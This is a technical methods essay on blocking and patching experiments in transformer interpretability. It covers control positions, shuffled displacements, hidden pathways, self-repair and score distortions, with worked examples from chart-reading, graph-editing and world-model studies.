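Niu and colleagues checked token counts in a separate experiment on bar height. Restoring the tokens around the changed top of a bar gave a mean R of 0.783 in Qwen, compared with 0.328 for the unchanged body. The tops covered fewer tokens on average (21.8 against 53.2), so extra tokens could hardly explain the higher R. When the researchers kept only the questions where the top covered no more tokens than the body, the gap barely changed, going from 0.455 to 0.449 in Qwen and from 0.445 to 0.438 in InternVL. An experimenter can restrict a comparison between two resets in the same way.

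The body of the bar also shows why a control should not be too close to the signal. Its pixels are the same in both charts, yet restoring it recovered about a third of the answer difference in Qwen and almost half in InternVL. Some boundary tokens cover both regions, and the image encoder may already have spread height information to neighbouring tokens.

### Controls that cannot fail

A position control is useful only if resetting it could have lowered R. Suppose that restoring the source leaves the control state c unchanged. Then

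$$h_c^{\text{run 2}} = h_c^{\text{run 1}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_{\text{source + reset of } c} = R_{\text{source}}.$$

The reset writes in the vector that is already there, so the drop is zero however much damage resets at that layer usually do.

Resetting a control position does nothing if the source has not affected that position's state, so the experimenter compares the candidate with an intervention that had no effect. This always happens when the control comes before the source in a model whose positions attend only to themselves and earlier ones. It also happens when information from the source could have reached the control but did not before the reset layer.

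A control state can also move without being able to affect the answer. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) gives an example from patching. Xun trained a small eight-layer transformer to predict what happens in invented causal systems when someone sets one variable to a chosen value. The model's input can include plain observations in which two variables move in opposite directions, although raising one raises the other. These observations often mislead the model about the direction of the effect.

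For systems where this happened, Xun copied states from a run in which zeros replaced the observations. On a scale built like R, copying the states at the observations' positions gave about 1 in each of the first four layers. It gave exactly 0.000 in the last layer, because no later layer remains to carry information from those positions to the answer. A control reset in the last layer would also have given exactly zero.

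### Did the bar states move?

The chart-reading study's two bar controls lowered R by 0.001 or less in both models. Whether this supports the special role of the series name depends on how far restoring the legend moved the bar states.

The order of the tokens should be checked first. Vision-language models usually feed image tokens into the language model row by row from the top left, so a bar token can attend to the legend only if the legend comes earlier. A code template in the paper places the plotting area between 16.5 and 86.5 per cent of the image's height, measured from the bottom. The legend goes into a fixed slot, but Niu and colleagues do not say where it is. If the legend is above the plot, every bar token comes after it and could have attended to it. If it is below the plot, no bar token could have changed, so both zeros were inevitable. If it is inside the plot, whether a token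 could attend to it may differ between the top and bottom of the same bar.

Even if bars can attend to the legend, their states may not have taken in information from it between the source layer and the reset layer. Niu and colleagues do not report which layers they used or how far any state moved. In Qwen, R and its interval are the same to three decimals with either bar reset as with no reset, as they would be if the reset had nothing to undo. In InternVL, resetting the target bars lowered R from 0.910 to 0.909. A reset that changed nothing would have given the same rounded figure, apart from numerical noise, so at least some of those states probably moved slightly.

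The category name is a more informative control than the bars. It comes after both the image and the series name in the prompt, so its states can depend on either. The category and series names are both invented words of three or four letters, which makes the two resets similar in size. In Qwen, resetting the category name lowered R by 0.035, so the reset must have changed its states. The contrast between this drop and the series name's 0.426 is therefore better evidence of selectivity than the zeros at the bars.

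Experimenters could settle such questions by reporting the distance that each state moves. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measures the size of an intervention as the length of the change divided by the length of the original state. In a blocking test, the same ratio would be

$$\rho_c = \frac{\|h_c^{\text{run 2}} - h_c^{\text{run 1}}\|}{\|h_c^{\text{run 1}}\|}.$$

When a location contains several tokens, the experimenter can join their vectors end to end before computing the lengths. Runs 1 and 2 already supply both vectors, so this costs no extra passes. The invented results below show how the ratio helps:

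| Location reset | Distance moved, ρ | Drop in R |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Control position X | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Control position Y | 0.0002 | 0.00 |

Position X moved almost as far as the candidate, yet resetting it caused little drop in the effect, which is good evidence that it matters which position is reset. Position Y had not moved, so there was nothing to reset. Dividing each drop by the distance moved would be a mistake, because a small movement in a direction that later layers use can matter more than a large movement in another direction.

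If none of the available controls moves far enough, the experimenter can add a random change to one of them, equal in size to the candidate's displacement. This at least shows whether the model is sensitive to changes at that position. The experimenter can also mention a second series in the prompt, for example by adding that the chart also shows Zede. If the legend swap involves Zede, the states at that word could also take in information from the legend and move, even though the question does not ask about Zede. This works best with three or more series, because with only two, Zede's colour also determines the other series' colour.

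The choice of layer also favours the candidate, because Niu and colleagues tested every control at the layer chosen for the series name. The category name might have had a larger effect a few layers higher or lower. A fairer comparison would use the pilot questions to find the best layer for each control, then test each control at that layer on the held-out questions. In Qwen, scanning three controls over up to 27 layers with 100 questions would take at most 8,100 forward passes. Clamping each position from just above the source would avoid the need to choose a layer.

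### Editing a graph fact

Mohapatra and Bassett used random directions as controls instead of other positions. They tested Gemma-2-9B from Google ("Gemma") and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba ("Qwen3"), a different model from the Qwen in the chart-reading study. Each prompt describes a graph of three nodes with invented names, such as Pibepaka, and states whether each of the directed edges A→B, B→C and A→C is present or absent.

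In one version of the prompt, the question is whether A→B and B→C are both present, which would complete a path from A to C. In the other, the question is only whether the direct edge A→C is present. The model answers with one of two letters, and a key in the prompt shows which letter means true. Half of the prompts reverse the key. The score is the logit of the letter for "true" minus the logit of the letter for "false".

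To edit a fact, Mohapatra and Bassett run the model on two reference prompts that differ only in whether the edge is present. They take the difference between the activations at the tokens that state the fact and add it to the same tokens in the test prompt, just before layer 12. The text of the prompt does not change, but the model should now answer as if the fact were different.

The same edit is applied under both questions. If B→C is present, the answer to the path question depends on A→B. The answer to the direct-edge question never does, so that question serves as a control. An edit that simply pushed the model towards "true" would shift both answers.

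For the source control, the researchers randomly rearrange the entries of the added vector and flip some of their signs. For example, (3, −1, 0, 2) might become (−2, 3, 0, 1), which has the same length but a different direction. They make two such vectors for each edit.

The researchers keep the edit in place and reset later states at layer 23 of 42 in Gemma and layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3. The reset covers every token from the end of the question to the end of the input, including the key and the reply instructions. Two controls for the reset shuffle the displacement it would make. They run the reset and both controls with the real edit and with each shuffled edit.

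Each test case has 24 edited runs, one for each combination of three versions of the edit, four later conditions (no reset, the reset and two shuffled resets) and two questions. It also has one unedited run for each question. The experiment used 2,304 prompts built from 12 sets of node names. Before any edits, Gemma answered 99.1 per cent correctly and Qwen3 98.0 per cent.

### The difference of differences

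To combine these runs, let q be the score. Let σ be +1 when the edit makes an absent edge present and −1 when it makes a present edge absent. For question t, the effect of the edit after subtracting the average effect of its two shuffled versions is

$$\tilde{E}_t = \sigma\left[(q_{\text{fact},t} - q_{\text{base},t}) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}(q_{\text{shuffled }k,t} - q_{\text{base},t})\right]
= \sigma\left[q_{\text{fact},t} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} q_{\text{shuffled }k,t}\right].$$

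The score from the unedited run cancels. Mohapatra and Bassett then average over prompts and subtract the effect under the irrelevant question from the effect under the relevant one. They call the result *task selectivity*:

$$T = \langle\tilde{E}_{\text{relevant}}\rangle - \langle\tilde{E}_{\text{irrelevant}}\rangle.$$

Suppose the edit moves the relevant answer by 15 logits, and its shuffled versions move it by 1 on average. The edit moves the irrelevant answer by 2 logits, and the shuffled versions move it by 1 on average. Subtracting the shuffled averages gives adjusted effects of 14 and 1, so T, the difference between them, is 13.

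They compute T separately for each later condition. The controlled reduction D is how much the reset lowers T, minus how much its shuffled versions lower it on average:

$$D = (T_{\text{intact}} - T_{\text{reset}}) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}(T_{\text{intact}} - T_k)
= \frac{T_1 + T_2}{2} - T_{\text{reset}}.$$

For the A→B edit in Gemma, selectivity is 13.14 logits without a reset, 6.43 with the reset and 13.30 on average with the shuffled resets. The reset lowers selectivity by 6.71 logits, while the shuffled resets raise it by an average of 0.16. The difference between these two changes is 6.87 logits, which is also 13.30 − 6.43.

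T_intact cancels in D, so D alone could be misleading. If T is 10 without a reset, 10 with the reset, and 15 with the shuffled versions, D is 5 even though the reset blocked nothing. Readers need all three values to rule this out. In the Gemma example, the plain and controlled reductions nearly agree, so the subtraction makes little difference.

Selectivity also combines two effects that could change separately. If the effects under the relevant and irrelevant questions are 14 and 1, a reset could halve T by lowering the 14 to 7.5 or by raising the 1 to 7.5. Only the first would mean the reset had blocked the edit's useful effect. Mohapatra and Bassett report only selectivity for the resets, so it would help to see the two effects separately.

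### Results for the three facts

The table gives the selectivity without a reset, the controlled reduction, and the share, which is the controlled reduction divided by the selectivity without a reset. The paper reports the logits but not the shares.

| Fact edited | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: reduction | Share | Qwen3: selectivity | Qwen3: reduction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 13.14 [12.52, 13.68] | 6.87 [6.28, 7.39] | 52% | 36.47 [35.24, 37.86] | 35.21 [33.97, 36.59] | 97% |
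| B→C | 14.14 [13.39, 14.90] | 5.96 [5.52, 6.37] | 42% | 37.57 [35.93, 39.04] | 36.26 [34.68, 37.64] | 97% |
| A→C | 17.24 [16.81, 17.73] | 8.60 [7.97, 9.33] | 50% | 52.46 [50.83, 54.36] | 51.30 [49.74, 53.08] | 98% |

The intervals come from resampling the sets of node names. Mohapatra and Bassett widened them to allow for 12 comparisons, so that about 95 per cent of the time all 12 should contain their true values. All 12 intervals are far from zero.

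The reset removes roughly half of the selectivity in Gemma and almost all of it in Qwen3, but the two models may differ less than this suggests. Gemma's reset comes about 55 per cent of the way through the layers and Qwen3's at 80 per cent, so Gemma has many more layers left in which the last position can read the edited fact again.

The reset also includes the last input position, which carries most of the effect near the top of the model, whichever route the effect took to get there. The Qwen3 result therefore suggests that by layer 32 the last stretch of the prompt already carried almost all of the edit's effect on the answer. It doesn't show that the words of the response key specifically relay that effect. Resetting those words but not the last token would test this more directly.

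The shuffled resets cannot settle this question, because they change the same positions as the real reset. A random change at the last position may have little effect even if the signal reached that position directly from the fact's statement. Settling the question would also require a position control, just as the chart-reading study would benefit from a direction control.

In a separate experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett reset single attention heads and found much smaller effects. The prompts asked whether Fact 1 was present, and editing the states from the fact number onwards made the model answer about Fact 2 instead. They also tested the reverse, switching from Fact 2 to Fact 1. When the two facts required opposite answers, the edit lowered Gemma's score for the answer to the written question from 8.99 to −8.97, and Qwen3's from 24.10 to −24.13.

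They then reset one head's output to its unedited value while leaving the edit in place. After subtracting the random controls, the recovery was:

| Model | Earlier head | Later head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.203 logits (1.13%) | 0.288 logits (1.61%) |
| Qwen3 | 0.299 logits (0.62%) | 0.661 logits (1.37%) |

All four intervals exclude zero, so the effects are reliable but very small. Each reset leaves 671 other heads active in Gemma and 1,599 in Qwen3, and many of them could carry the same information. These percentages are not directly comparable to the shares for the graph facts because they come from a different edit and a different score.

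### What shuffled displacements do not match

A shuffled displacement has the same length as the original but almost no overlap with its direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given direction. The models that Srivastav tested have states with 2,048 entries, so this share is about 0.05 per cent. If later layers read 20 directions, a random displacement would have only about 1 per cent of its squared length along them.

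Mohapatra and Bassett note that layers may communicate through a few directions in the residual stream. If so, almost any change along those directions would have more effect than a shuffled one. A larger effect than the shuffled controls therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the reset removed information about this particular fact.

A stricter control would use a displacement that the model produces naturally. For a prompt where the A→B edit matters, the experimenter could measure the change that editing A→C causes at the same later tokens. They would then scale this change to the length of the reset. If adding it reduced selectivity as much as the reset did, the result would not be specific to A→B.

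Shuffling also fails to preserve the length of the state that results. Suppose the candidate's state has length 10 both with and without the edit, and the reset moves it by 5. The reset state has length 10, but a random displacement of length 5 is nearly at right angles to the state, so the result has length

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2.$$

Transformers rescale each vector before a layer uses it. The control's longer vector shrinks more, which weakens the rest of its content by about a tenth. The reset does not cause this weakening.

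Mohapatra and Bassett avoid this problem in the single-head experiment. They split the displacement d into a part parallel to the original state h and a part at right angles to it, then randomise only the second part while keeping its length. The new displacement d′ has the same length as d and the same dot product with h, so

$$\|h+d'\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2h\cdot d' + \|d'\|^2 = \|h+d\|^2.$$

The same construction would work for resetting whole states.

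### How large non-specific effects can be

The effect of a random change varies widely between studies, so an experimenter cannot assume it is negligible. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, found a large effect in a patching experiment on arithmetic word problems. They let a model write out its reasoning, saved the states at each token, and copied one state at a time into a run on the same problem that asked for only the final number. Each copied state replaced the state at the last prompt position in the same layer.

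For Llama 3.1 8B, they took about 65,000 patches that had led to a right answer. They then rotated each copied vector away from its original direction without changing its length:

| Cosine similarity to the original vector | Patches that still led to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (unchanged) | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 (random direction) | 20.7% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that general disturbance accounts for about a fifth of the effect. The steady decline supports their claim that the vector's content matters, but the comparison favours the original patches because they had all already succeeded. The researchers left out the failed patches because random vectors might have turned some of them into successes by chance, but such successes are also part of the non-specific effect.

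Over all patches, the original vectors succeeded only 20 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the group of layers. Some of these successes may come from the 8.7 per cent of problems that the model solves without a patch. Measuring the original vectors' advantage over random vectors would require testing random vectors on the same full set. A blocking test should likewise apply the control to every held-out question, including those where the reset had no effect.

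Srivastav found a much smaller non-specific effect in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding a vector for Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in its answers to English prompts from 0 to 99.4 per cent, while a random vector of equal length raised it to only 2.7 per cent. With Chinese prompts, the share was 89.0 per cent without intervention, 86.6 per cent with a random vector and 0.1 per cent with a vector towards English. In the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, random vectors caused some drift between languages. The non-specific effect can therefore depend on the model and the layer, so it needs to be measured for each blocking test.

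Randomly chosen components are another useful control when the candidate is a group of heads or MLPs. After locating the effect of the misleading observations, Xun searched for a small set of components that could explain it. The eight that did best on one group of causal systems restored only 0.20 on eight held-out systems, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.67. On average, they restored 0.25 more than random components, but a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.19, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

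Comparing a candidate with more random alternatives makes it less likely to come first by luck. With two alternatives, a candidate that is no better than the others would still come first one time in three. With 19, the chance falls to one in 20. Mohapatra and Bassett used only two shuffled versions for each intervention, but they averaged the results over many prompts. A test on a single prompt, or on one chosen set of components, needs many more random alternatives.

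## Why the effect may fall without mediation, or survive despite it

In run 3 of a blocking test, the source has its donor value while the candidate has the value the model computed without the restoration. No input produces this combination. The mismatch may change what later layers compute and lower R, even if the candidate passed on none of the signal. R may also hardly fall when the candidate does pass on the signal, because another route or a later component compensates for the reset.

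### A source and a candidate that do not match

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an internal state divergent if it lies outside the range that a model reaches on ordinary inputs. Combining parts of two ordinary states can produce a divergent one. Suppose the ordinary states of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the edge.

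A blocking test combines states from different runs at different positions, rather than mixing coordinates within one state. The restored source is an ordinary state from the donor run, and the reset candidate is an ordinary state from run 1, so checking either vector alone would show nothing unusual. A more useful check compares a later state that depends on both, such as the one at the last prompt token, with the states that ordinary prompts produce there.

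Divergence is harmless if later layers do not respond to it. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but become active under an intervention. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. One of these units computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every ordinary input. To move a class B input into class A, they add the difference between the two class averages. This raises the score of one class B input from 0 to 0.5, and the entire increase comes from that unit. The intervention appears to work, but it relies on a unit that ordinary class A inputs never use.

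A hidden pathway can also imitate mediation. With s and m again standing for the source and mediator settings, two invented models produce R as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{joint signal:}\quad R &= 0.5s + 0.4\max(0,\ s+m-1)\\
\text{mismatch:}\quad R &= 0.9s - 0.4\max(0,\ s-m)
\end{aligned}$$

| Run | s | m | R in both models | Later unit, joint signal | Later unit, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
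| 1: unpatched receiver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: source restored | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: source restored, candidate reset | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5: candidate's new value inserted alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have a blocking effect of 0.4 and an insertion effect of zero. In the joint-signal model, a later unit combines the candidate's new value with information from the bypass and contributes 0.4 to the answer in run 2. In the mismatch model, the later unit is inactive in run 2, but the reset activates it, and it then reduces support for the donor's answer.

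The experimenter cannot tell these models apart by their scores, but can do so by recording the later units' activations in runs 1, 2 and 3 and looking for units that are active only in run 3. In the mismatch model, holding those units at their run 2 values while repeating run 3 would bring R back to 0.9. The joint-signal model has no such units. Many current models use activation functions that seldom give exactly zero, so a practical criterion would count a unit as active if its activation falls outside the range seen on several hundred ordinary prompts.

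Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to, and repeating the intervention in other contexts. They propose a training loss that keeps learned interventions closer to ordinary states, but the loss doesn't apply to a plain reset, which isn't learned.

Testing in other contexts matters because a mismatch can leave the answer unchanged in one context and change it in another. In a second example from Grant and colleagues, an intervention gives class A a score of 0.25 and class C a score of v − 0.5, where v comes from the context. Class A wins when v is 0.5, but when v is 0.8, class C wins with 0.30, although it would score only −0.2 in that context without the intervention. A score that compares only two answers would not show that a third had won, so the experimenter should also check what the model writes in run 3.

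For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the probability of each answer separately. In these invented results, M falls from 4 to 1 in two different ways:

| Run | Donor's answer | Receiver's answer | All other answers | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: source restored | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 3: if the reset removes a signal | 73% | 27% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3: if the reset damages the model | 5.4% | 2.0% | 92.6% | 1.0 |

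A reset that removes the source's signal should restore the receiver's answer. If the source's and receiver's answers both lose probability to unrelated ones instead, the effect more likely fell because the reset damaged the model's computation.

### What mixing costs in practice

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on world models, networks that predict the next frames of a game or simulation and then build on their own predictions. They edited an internal state once and let the model continue. One step later, they reset one component of the model's state to its value from the unedited run. The component was either the current state (the newest frame or the model's compressed version of it) or the memory of earlier steps.

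The table shows how much the edit improves later predictions over the unedited run, in percentage points of each task's quality score, averaged over steps 9 to 24. The first row uses an edit copied from a run on the real image, and the other rows use edits from a trained editor.

| World model and task | No reset | Current state reset | Memory reset | Both reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | +12.88 | −1.20 | +11.97 | 0 |
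| DIAMOND, CoinRun | +0.41 | −0.96 | −1.85 | 0 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | +4.95 | +4.77 | +0.28 | 0 |
| STORM, Crafter | −1.21 | +0.11 | −0.28 | 0 |

In DreamerV3, the memory carries nearly all of the benefit. The CoinRun row is harder to explain. Resetting either component alone makes the predictions worse than in the unedited run, but resetting both restores that run's predictions exactly. The edit raised the score by 0.41 points, whereas adding the two components' contributions would give a change of −1.85 − 0.96 = −2.81 points. Yao and colleagues warn that resetting one component "creates a hybrid state" in which the components may no longer be compatible. They give no intervals for these CoinRun averages, so chance may also play a part.

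A reset can also improve the result, as in STORM, where the edit did harm and resetting either component removed most or all of that harm. The sign of a loss therefore cannot show whether a component passed on useful information. In a blocking test, an R below zero after the reset suggests that the states left in place push the answer away from the donor's, either on their own or because of the mismatch.

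To estimate how much harm mixing does in general, Yao and colleagues repeated the resets after random edits of equal size. Resetting DreamerV3's memory on Cartpole removed 4.68 points of the trained edit's benefit, but only 0.05 points after a random edit. In five of the 12 comparisons that included this control, the interval for the difference between the two losses excluded zero. If a random edit barely changes the later states, the reset has little to undo, and the control underestimates the harm from mixing.

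A separate experiment in the chart-reading study compares mixed and matching states more cleanly. Niu and colleagues made sets of four charts by combining two heights of the target bar with two axis scales, so that each chart had a different right answer. They tried to move the model from one chart's answer to that of the chart with both a different bar height and a different axis scale. They took the bar and axis states either from that chart (matching) or from two charts that each had only one of the changes (mixed), and patched the same positions in both conditions.

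Across 500 such sets, R in InternVL was 0.977 whether the states came from one chart or two. In Qwen, R was 0.867 with states from one chart and 0.803 with states from two. The share of cases in which Qwen ranked the intended answer first among the four fell from 99.6 to 90.8 per cent.

Mixing therefore lowered Qwen's R by 0.064. That is more than the 0.035 drop from resetting the category name in the blocking test, but far less than the 0.426 drop from resetting the series name. These figures are not directly comparable, because the mixed states here were image tokens entering the language model. Still, Qwen seems more sensitive to mixed states than InternVL, which may explain part of its larger blocking effect.

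An experimenter could test this by restoring the legend and then overwriting the series name with its run 2 value from another chart. The second chart would need the same series name, colour and legend layout, but different bars. The inserted state should contain the same colour information, so a drop in R would suggest that the mixture itself is disruptive. If R does not drop, the original blocking effect is more likely to reflect the missing legend information.

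### Parallel routes and later compensation

When a parallel route is also enough to produce the effect, resetting the candidate does not lower R, but run 5 still raises it. The experimenter can confirm this redundancy by resetting the candidate and the suspected parallel route together. If R falls only under the joint reset, either route alone was enough to produce the effect.

Some apparent redundancy comes from saturation inside the model. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions whose scores are otherwise equal, and the candidate and a bypass each add 4 to the score of the correct one. With both contributions, that position gets a weight of 99.97 per cent. With only one, it still gets 98.2 per cent, so resetting the candidate hardly changes what the head copies.

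Later components can also change their output in response to the reset, which researchers call self-repair. In the best-known case, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small in 2022. When they knocked out the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads that they called backup name movers made up for part of the loss. A 2023 study of the "Hydra effect" found that later components compensated for about 70 per cent of a loss, as Heimersheim and Nanda report. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2 logits to the right answer would lower the score by only 0.6.

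Later work found that some of these backups barely respond when the name movers are reset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much resetting each backup head lowered the right name's score, before and after resetting the name movers. Four of the eight documented backups resemble name movers in normal operation, but for three of these, the effect changed by at most 0.02 logits. Other backups changed more. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the right name's score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

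*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a more uniform response. The study ranked 141 heads twice, once by their effect in the intact model and once by how much that effect grew after the three main name movers were removed. It scored each ranking by the chance that a documented backup ranks above another head (50 per cent for a random ranking). The first ranking scored 60 per cent and the second 94 per cent. The two studies' results may differ because they removed heads and measured growth in different ways. Neither result supports ranking backups by single resets in an intact model.

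*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also questions whether later components become active in response to an ablation. It argues that the capacity to compensate is always present and that removing a component only releases it. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer and a later component always writes −0.7 times the head's contribution. Together they contribute 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 logits. Removing the head also removes the later component's −1.4 logits, so the score falls by only 0.6, as if a backup had supplied 1.4 logits. Recording the later component's output in the intact run distinguishes the two explanations, because an opposing component already writes −1.4 there, while a dormant backup writes nothing.

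*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. The study removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time. The backup heads' net contribution rose, while copy suppression, in which heads lower the score of a token about to be copied, fell almost to zero. When the study cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the selected backups barely responded or contributed slightly less. A blocking test that resets a whole state may therefore trigger compensation that a test of one connection does not.

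Resetting all the heads in GPT-2 small lowers the score by 3.68 logits, while resetting the circuit alone lowers it by 4.75. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs. Compensation does not explain it, because if the other heads had compensated for the loss of the circuit, resetting them as well would have lowered the score further instead of raising it. Leaving later components free can therefore make the measured loss too large as well as too small.

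To look for compensation, the experimenter compares the outputs of later components in runs 2 and 3. If some change in a way that favours the donor's answer, the experimenter repeats run 3 with those components held at their run 2 values. For example, R might be 0.80 with the source restored, 0.72 after the reset, and 0.35 after the reset with the later heads held fixed. The later heads had then compensated for 0.37 of the loss. Even the full loss of 0.45 may be an underestimate, because a head held at its run 2 value still passes on what it received from the candidate in that run.

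### Scores and ratios that distort the size

Even when a reset removes a real signal, the choice of score can hide much of the loss. Suppose M is −10 in the receiver run and 10 in the donor run, and the model gives almost all probability to these two answers. The table compares R computed from M with R computed from the probability of the donor's answer:

| M after the intervention | R from M | R from probability |
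|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −4 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

A reset that lowers M from 10 to 4 removes 30 per cent of the restoration measured by M, but only 2 per cent measured by the probability. Between 4 and −4, the probability exaggerates the loss instead. The log-probability of the donor's answer alone also saturates near the top, still giving an R of about 0.998 when M is 4. A loss that appears in M but barely in the probability is a sign of saturation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, and they trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree.

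A small source effect makes the blocked share unstable. If the source effect is 0.90 and the blocking effect is 0.36, the share is 40 per cent. An error of 0.04 in the source effect would put the share between 38 and 42 per cent. With effects of 0.05 and 0.02, the share is again 40 per cent, but the same error would put it between 22 and 200 per cent. In the CoinRun case above, the edit's benefit was only 0.41 points, so losses of 1.37 and 2.26 points give shares of 334 and 551 per cent. When the interval for the source effect comes close to zero, the study should report the drop and leave out the share.

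Two studies can also get different averages from the same results. Niu and colleagues compute R for each question and then average. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the mean effect by the mean total effect. Suppose one question has a gap of 20 between the donor's and the receiver's scores, and the restoration closes 10 of it. Another has a gap of 2, and the restoration closes all of it:

$$\text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{20}+\frac{2}{2}\right) = 0.75, \qquad
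\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{10+2}{20+2} \approx 0.55.$$

The first average counts both questions equally, and the second gives more weight to questions with large gaps. Either is valid, but studies being compared should use the same one. If the two averages differ greatly, a plot of R against the size of the gap should show which questions cause the difference.

The median is useful here too. For each question, Niu and colleagues divided the restoration from the changed top of a bar by the restoration from the whole bar. In Qwen, these ratios had a mean of 0.857 and a median of 0.944, so a minority of low ratios pulled the mean down. With Qwen's wider token selection, the mean was 0.960 and the median 0.994. Dividing the two mean restorations, 0.912 and 0.950, also gives 0.960, so the mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means can agree even when some questions differ from the rest.

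### Restoration above 100 per cent

Copying part of the donor's state can move the answer further than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this in Pythia-410m with their pairs of movie reviews. Copying the whole states at the two words that differ produced 120.3 per cent of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7 per cent at layer 15. The lower ends of both intervals were at least 104 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models in this experiment to exceed 100 per cent.

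The effect can exceed 100 per cent because the patch covers only the two words' positions at layer 14. Copying every position in that layer would give exactly 100 per cent, so adding the other positions must lower the effect by about 20 points. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem with heads that make the right answer less likely. An experimenter who restores the helpful heads but not the harmful ones can get more than full recovery.

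An R above 1 can hide a loss in a blocking test. If restoring the source gives an R of 1.2 and the reset lowers it to 1.0, the answer still looks fully restored, although the reset removed a sixth of the source effect. Capping R at 1 would make the measured drop zero, so Niu and colleagues are right not to cap their values. The experimenter can restore the remaining positions one group at a time to find those that counteract the source's effect.

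A result of 120 per cent at a complete cut, such as all positions of one layer, would mean that the experiment broke one of the conditions for such a cut. For example, the two inputs might differ in length, later layers might be using stored values from another run, or random elements of the model, such as dropout, might still be switched on. The excess would then be an error to correct, not evidence of how the model works.

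Learned directions are a different matter. Some methods copy only the part of a state that lies along a direction trained to change the answer, and this can exceed 100 per cent even at a complete cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. The donor's state differs from the receiver's by Δ = (1, 0), and the score changes by w · Δ, with w = (1, 1). Copying the whole difference has an effect of 1. Copying only the part along a unit vector d has an effect of

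$$(d\cdot w)(d\cdot\Delta),$$

which is greatest when d lies halfway between w and Δ. There d is about (0.924, 0.383), and the effect is 1.307 × 0.924 ≈ 1.207. The patch moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), so it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. The extra effect comes from that change.

On the movie reviews, a direction trained in this way in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. This was at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state gives exactly 100 per cent of the effect of replacing the input. Resetting only a learned direction in a blocking test could also inflate the result. If this caused a larger loss than resetting the whole state, it would not show that the direction carries the signal more purely, so the experimenter should report both resets.

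### Which run to add

The table gives possible explanations for common results, along with the run or measurement that would help separate them. "Insertion" means run 5.

| Observed pattern | Possible explanations | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| The reset lowers R, and insertion raises it | The candidate passes on a signal that works alone, or any change of that size at the candidate moves the score | Repeat both with random changes of equal size at the candidate |
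| The reset lowers R, but insertion does nothing | The signal also needs the bypass, or later layers react to the mismatch | Repeat run 3, holding units that are active only there at their run 2 values |
| The reset does nothing, but insertion raises R | A parallel route suffices, or later components compensate | Reset the candidate and the suspected route together; separately, repeat run 3 with later components held at their run 2 values |
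| Neither the reset nor insertion changes R | The source never reached the candidate, or the candidate's change does not affect the answer at this layer | Compare the candidate's vectors in runs 1 and 2, then try a clamp |
| Resetting the control also lowers R | The signal spread to the control, or changes at that position do damage | Insert the control's run 2 value alone, then try random changes of equal size there |
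| R falls under a clamp but not after a one-layer reset | The candidate reads the source again in higher layers, the signal arrives through a third position, or the long mixture does damage | Reset one layer and cut the candidate's attention to the source above it, then do the same for other positions |
| The reset brings R below zero | The remaining states oppose the donor's answer, or the mixture does damage | Reset every position at that layer, which must return R to zero, then leave out one group at a time |
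| Restoring the source brings R above 1 | Other positions would oppose the source if restored, or the code is wrong | Restore every position at that layer, which must give exactly 1 |

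## What a blocked effect says about information transfer

Suppose that resetting the series name lowers R, that random changes of the same size do not, and that inserting the series name's new value alone raises R. It is tempting to conclude that the model transfers Vije's colour from the legend to the word "Vije" and reads it there. That conclusion combines four claims, which need different evidence:

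| Claim | In the legend example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Resetting the series name shrinks the effect of restoring the legend | Runs 2 and 3, with controls |
| Passage | Part of the legend's effect reaches the answer through the series name | Signs that the drop does not come from a mismatch, such as a positive insertion effect |
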